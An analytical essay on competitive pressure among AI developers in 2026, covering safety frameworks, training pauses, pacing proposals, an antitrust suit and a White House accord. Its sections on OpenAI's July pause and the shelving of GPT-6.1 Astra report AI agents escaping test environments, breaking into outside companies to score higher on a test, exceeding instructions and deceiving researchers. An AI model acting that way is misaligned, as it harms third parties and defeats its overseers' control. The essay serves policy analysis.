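Direct government spending explains very little of the American AI boom. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend about 400 times the 2024 request on capital projects in 2026. Some companies depend much more on the government, such as Palantir, which has won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. Washington is also subsidizing chip factories, partly because of its rivalry with China, with $39 billion in grants under a 2022 law. But those grants equal only about 5% of what the four companies expected to spend in 2026, and the government is paying them out over several years.

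The state plays a larger part in China. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) reports a $560 billion plan for information infrastructure and says the city of Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, expects to have nearly 90 data centres. The plan covers more than AI, and the United States still has about ten times as many AI data centres. If rivalry is driving public spending anywhere, it is more likely to be in China, although Beijing's stated aim is economic growth.

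In the United States, rivalry with China has been more prominent as an argument against rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. By May 2026 China had become an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

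People who profit from citing rivalry with China can still be right, and the argument doesn't always win. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. People have also cited the rivalry in support of opposite policies. The Biden administration and Anthropic used it to argue for keeping chips from China, while Nvidia and Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible.

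A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose China is six months behind and a safety test delays every American release by one month. The lead in released models would fall to five months and stay there, because the delays don't add up from one model to the next. If a rule slowed American research by a tenth, the United States would lose more than a month of progress every year, and the lead would be gone in about five years if China kept its pace. Chinese developers also face delays, because China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

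## What developers did when holding back meant losing ground

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing what they would do if a rival pressed on without comparable safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one calls for. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

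The third condition gets easier to meet as the rival gets more reckless. If a system that helps people make weapons is already on sale, a second one adds less danger than the first did. The fourth requires OpenAI only to be more careful than the least careful developer, which could be a very low standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the whole policy "isn't much of a commitment". It also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities, the highest level in the framework. OpenAI's Astra model may have reached that level in cybersecurity sixteen months later.

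### From pausing to matching

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

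The promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI wrote something similar six months later.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development altogether. The company explains why in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which it still listed as current on December 2. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous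 AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

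| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

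None of these covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change, and does not promise to delay in it. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

There is a good argument for some change of this kind. In the laboratory AI race described earlier, a player who always chose Safe lost the prize to any rival who departed from Safe once, while a player who copied the rival's last move did not. Anthropic's second commitment is a form of copying, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitments apply.

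In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, objected that Anthropic had gone back on its word and treated the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Readers also dispute how much Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that an older description of such commitments did not explicitly mention one developer pausing alone, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other developers weren't pausing.

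Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before competition had tested it. It also assumes that its own actions would not change what its rivals do. But GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, which suggests that rivals do follow its example to some extent, although a company gives up far less by copying a policy than by copying a pause.

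### Holding back Mythos Preview

The table lists four occasions in 2026 when developers held back more than these policies required. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it learns by trial and error.

| Month | What the developer held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
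| April | Anthropic: general sale of Claude Mythos Preview | No clear end date | Sales of its other models |
| July | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | Existing products and smaller training runs |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor in November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales of its current models |

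On April 7, Anthropic revealed that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly makers of important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything comparable. It said at the outset that it did not plan to put this model on general sale, but hoped to offer others of the same class later.

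The head start was short because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, and it performed about as well as Anthropic's model on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic could hold back its own model, but it couldn't control how long defenders would have before attackers could buy something similar elsewhere. Even a few weeks would have helped a software maker that could find and fix flaws quickly, but they would have been much less useful to one whose customers take months to install updates.

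It is unclear how long Anthropic would have kept the restriction voluntarily. In June the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. From then on, the government partly decided who could use Anthropic's best systems. By July the company also had a successor, Claude Mythos 5, so it would have lost less by holding back the older model.

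Anthropic gave up whatever a general release would have earned, but its revenue still grew very quickly. It was also short of computing power, and a company in that position loses less by withholding a large model because it can use the chips that would have run it to serve customers of its other models.

### OpenAI's pause after the break-ins

OpenAI's pause in July followed an accident. On July 21 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

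OpenAI paused only part of its work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

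OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a sum. It said that monitoring, in which automated systems watch what a model does and alert staff, adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity being watched. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had also moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training towards safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

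These costs last, but a company can bear them and stay in a race. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a fixed prize, cutting spending by 10% lowered a company's expected profit by only about half a percent.

A developer that pauses for two weeks loses little ground. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 7% in two weeks. Stopping one stage of training for that long should set a developer back by less than two weeks of progress, because researchers can do other work in the meantime.

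Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also stopped some of its work. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But Anthropic did not disclose its pause until about the start of September, so the pause could not have encouraged OpenAI to extend its own. The two companies seem to have stopped for similar reasons at around the same time, and neither case shows what happens when one developer stops and the other races.

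OpenAI said in early August that it still intended to release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters in August that there was great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects others to reach the same capability soon has less reason to think a long delay would keep it out of the world.

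The work OpenAI did during its July pause was not enough. In late September, it paused training again because its agents had escaped another secure test environment the previous weekend, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company had also just disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI may have resumed too early in August because it feared losing ground, or its engineers may have overestimated their repairs. This time it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

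### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, two days after news of the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

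This is stronger evidence of restraint than the July pause, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. It expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two companion models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Its customers still had a new and very capable model to buy, so OpenAI lost much less by shelving the next one than it would have by withdrawing from the market.

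The heads of rival companies had endorsed slowing down about two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had some reason to expect that they would hold back too. In the sense that matters for the theory, then, it was not acting alone either. It also had a reason to hold back that was unrelated to its rivals, because its agents had been in the news for months for breaking into other people's systems, and selling a model known to exceed its authority could have driven away customers and invited regulation.

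GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the gap left by the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra lasted only weeks. Competitors, including Anthropic, had released new models in the meantime. This may have put pressure on OpenAI, but the timing fits just as well if its researchers had fixed the problem. The best way to tell would be to compare the two models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If GPT-6.2 Astra passed by the same standard, OpenAI stopped holding back because it had fixed the problem it had cited. Competition would be a more likely explanation if OpenAI had lowered the standard.

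### A delay without an accident

Unlike OpenAI's two decisions, Anthropic's delay in November did not follow a break-in or a failed test. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions and human values. Anthropic might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the decision did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, and that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers.

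Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead. By the same measure as before, the cyber tasks that models can complete grow by about 23% in that time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models, and that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Those transfers could slow the company for longer than the delay itself. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to build better ones.

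Anthropic was also under pressure. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, on a day when more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. It still chose to give up time while its rivals were free to continue. Nobody can yet tell how well that choice will hold up, because the six weeks are not over. A harder test would come in January if Anthropic had not finished its safety work and a competitor had just released a better model.

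Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. His objection also applies to the November delay, because competitors can see when a model goes on sale but have to take Anthropic's word for when it starts training one. Outsiders can learn very late what happens inside a developer. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

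### Pressure to test faster

A developer can also give way to competition without announcing it, by spending less time testing a model before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into testing.

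OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder reported the same month that the company's updated framework relied more on automated tests that could keep up with faster releases, backed by in-depth reviews. Automated tests can cover more cases in a day than people can in a month, so shorter testing isn't always worse. But they mostly look for problems people have already thought of, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did something their testers had not planned for.

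Anthropic's policy in 2024 required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change also allowed a model to improve for longer between rounds.

All of this evidence dates from before the summer of 2026. Since then, OpenAI has required more monitoring during training and cancelled a model because of its test results. Embarrassing accidents may therefore lengthen a company's testing more than competition shortens it, at least for a few months afterward.

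### Whether caution pays

If caution won customers, a developer that held back would lose less ground. Amodei thinks caution does bring rewards, most clearly in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

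Amodei is much less definite about customers, saying only that a similar effect sometimes occurs. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. These would not have been sacrifices if Anthropic reliably regained what it lost by being cautious. Amodei also has an obvious interest in the claim. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

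The public rewarded Anthropic for one refusal. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government told federal agencies to stop using its products. Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But people who switched apps out of approval still got an excellent model immediately, so their choice doesn't show that customers would accept a worse one while its developer worked on safety.

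Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November delay was announced. The rise suggested that investors approved of the delay, but it could have been caused entirely by rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The delay might help Anthropic's finances at first by freeing chips to serve paying customers. The company may lose those customers only later, if its next model arrives after a rival's.

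## The 2026 proposals for AI companies to slow down together

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026, neither could count on its rivals to do the same. Over the same months, people inside the companies began asking for a way to slow down together. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

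### What the employees signed

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this process. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

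The next day Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures from three companies with the number of their employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
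| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Together that is about 4%. The share for Google is rough because people from all over Google signed, including its cloud business, while the count of 10,219 employees appears to cover only DeepMind.

The signatories' views don't show what the other 96% of employees think. They chose to sign, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues, and almost half of them worked for Anthropic, which had already called for such tools. But some employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement. Trask counted on the first day, when many employees may not have seen it, and others may have feared for their jobs. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 267 of its 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. A survey of a few hundred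 randomly chosen employees would be a much better guide to opinion inside the companies.

The statement is more useful as testimony about competitive pressure. Chief scientists know what their companies are training and why launch dates change, and the ones who signed agreed with their competitors' chief scientists that slowing down alone was hard. This is good evidence that they believe stopping would harm their companies, though it doesn't show how much. They also had some reason to blame competition, because doing so makes a company seem less responsible for its own speed. The statement wasn't independent of management either. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

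The Decoder points out that the signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger.

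Their request doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games everyone does better if everyone pauses. Companies in an assurance game may only need a way to check that rivals have paused, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to punish those that don't.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that the companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nine days earlier,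 *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called such behaviour a "warning shot".

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm it. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order.

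| Step | What it involves | Who had committed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give outside experts ongoing access like an employee's | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it | Nobody |

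Embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei's example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If every company had such evaluators and they reported promptly, a developer that slowed down would soon learn if a rival had not, and could speed up again before losing much. Openness matters for the same reason in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

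But evaluators at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Going first may reassure Anthropic's rivals without reducing the risk Anthropic takes by slowing down. Amodei therefore also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment.

Coordination among democracies would deal with that risk. If every American developer had to meet the same standard before moving on, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. They might still lose ground to China, which is why Amodei also wants global coordination.

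Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis all publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, but they may still help. In Khan's laboratory arms race, non-binding messages persuaded most players not to arm. But the leaders' statements should make no difference if each of the four companies would prefer to race when the others wait.

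### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. If four steelmakers agree to close a furnace each, steel becomes more expensive and the agreement is illegal, even though any of them could lawfully have closed a furnace on its own.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini applied this reasoning to AI. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California, and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly than they would under competition. They say the companies began coordinating with the July petition and did so mainly on September 12, when the other three companies endorsed Amodei's essay.

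The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, and that companies may lobby for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements, so the two sides share some fears.

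To win, the plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement. That may be difficult, because praising a competitor's essay in public isn't obviously a promise to do anything, and Amodei put figures on his proposals only in November. But if there was an agreement, a safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, although their professional society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

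Courts also have an economic reason to be suspicious of a pact to slow down. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a fixed prize, both expected to earn more when both halved their spending. Racing companies would therefore gain from such a pact even if AI were perfectly safe, so their wanting one is weak evidence that safety is the motive.

Felstead (2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao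 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption and thought the companies could manage without one, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that stifled competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't report how many people answered, so the answers offer useful arguments but are a poor measure of legal opinion.

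A business review letter would not have stopped the September suit, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. An act of Congress could have stopped it by exempting the companies from antitrust law. Congress passed a narrow exemption of this kind in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

How much the companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped a test environment, no company has to produce less. An agreement on how fast models may improve is much closer to a limit on production, as in the case of the steelmakers' furnaces. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the agreements that would most protect a company that slows down.

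None of the four companies immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment. Antitrust cases often last for years, and plaintiffs who win can receive three times their damages, so a suit like this can discourage companies from talking to each other well before a judge decides whether they broke the law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company leaders as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. They also promised protections against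 AI systems gaining unintended access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

There is no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee the effort. The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law later. Some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

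Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the two are quite different. An embedded evaluator has an employee's access and can watch a model in training. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and the company's own directors review the findings. Competitors would learn only what the company chose to publish, so the audits would do little to assure them that the company had slowed down. Rugaber and colleagues also mention no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

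Trump said the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth, and that the race with China would have no second place. A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel is a small part of the global coordination Amodei wants. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other was advancing. Trump saw little reason to go further, "because we're leading", although in the moratorium model a large lead makes pausing less risky.

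### Objections and replies

One objection is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei, who is proposing a slowdown, runs the company that is currently winning. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, after Trump's adviser David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a licensing office like the one for American drivers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

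Whether pacing helps the leader depends on which companies it slows. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both have to work at half speed, the follower needs a year to get where the leader is today, and by then the leader has made the same amount of progress. If only the leader has to slow to half speed, the follower catches up in a year. Exemptions like those Amodei describes therefore answer much of the objection that pacing helps the leader, but they also leave more companies free to race.

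Karpf's other objection is that an industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it, and Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to embedded evaluators as it withdrew its promise to pause. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

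Amodei partly accepts this argument. His essay of November 30 proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development. The evaluators would then have the government's backing. The law would not satisfy people who object to Anthropic drafting the rules. It also would not satisfy Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told the Associated Press that reducing the harm requires robust legal liability and a fundamental change in the dynamics of the race.

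Another worry is that rivals outside the agreement would overtake those inside it. Amodei once made this argument himself, writing that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going. This is one reason he still rejects a full pause. But he argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead if it keeps its export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

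The amount of time he wants makes this difficult, because the American lead in models seems to be only months. If American companies alone took an extra year to reach a dangerous capability, Chinese companies could get there first unless they slowed down too. Without a Chinese slowdown, democracies could safely gain a few months by coordinating, and the rest of the time would depend on China's agreement.

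Other critics think the proposals, including Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research, are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would delay it by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because researchers could keep working with older models.

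Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Over six generations, that would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra time he hoped for in September. The 14 days Anthropic was willing to wait on its own is only a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if every company had to wait. A company that feared losing ground would behave this way. But Amodei also calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, so Anthropic may be trying out a short wait before a longer one.

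### Pledges and conduct from September to December

AI companies kept releasing stronger models in the 12 weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic and other competitors also released new models. On the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

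The companies may still have begun to slow down. They had probably done much of the work on the autumn's models before September. Anthropic's delay to pretraining began in November and affects a model that customers could not have used for months anyway.

Twelve weeks is also too short to detect a moderate slowdown. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about 50% in 12 weeks. If every company had cut its pace by a quarter on September 12, the growth would have been about 36%. One strong new model or a small change in the tests could hide that difference.

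Comparing current progress with past progress could mislead even over a longer period. Amodei says progress sped up sharply in the summer and would still seem fast after a slowdown. A company could therefore be moving more slowly than it otherwise would, but still faster than it did in the spring. The dates on which companies start and finish training, and how long they hold finished models before release, would be better evidence. Embedded evaluators could confirm both. Anthropic has begun working with some, but its competitors would also have to let evaluators in to show whether the companies were slowing together.

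Any restraint so far has come from companies acting separately. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, and Anthropic called its November steps voluntary and unilateral. Hearing rivals endorse pacing may have made it easier for each company to hold back, but none has publicly made a delay conditional on a competitor's. The antitrust suit gives them a reason not to, because the plaintiffs object only to slowing down by agreement.

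Spending plans show no slowdown. Of the four largest builders of data centres, only Microsoft cut its spending forecast in October, and only slightly. But pacing, as Amodei describes it, doesn't require companies to spend less. A developer that starts training a model six weeks late can use the chips to serve customers or to study the safety of its existing models. OpenAI's closer monitoring increases the demand for chips. Companies could follow a pacing agreement for years while building data centres as fast as they do now.
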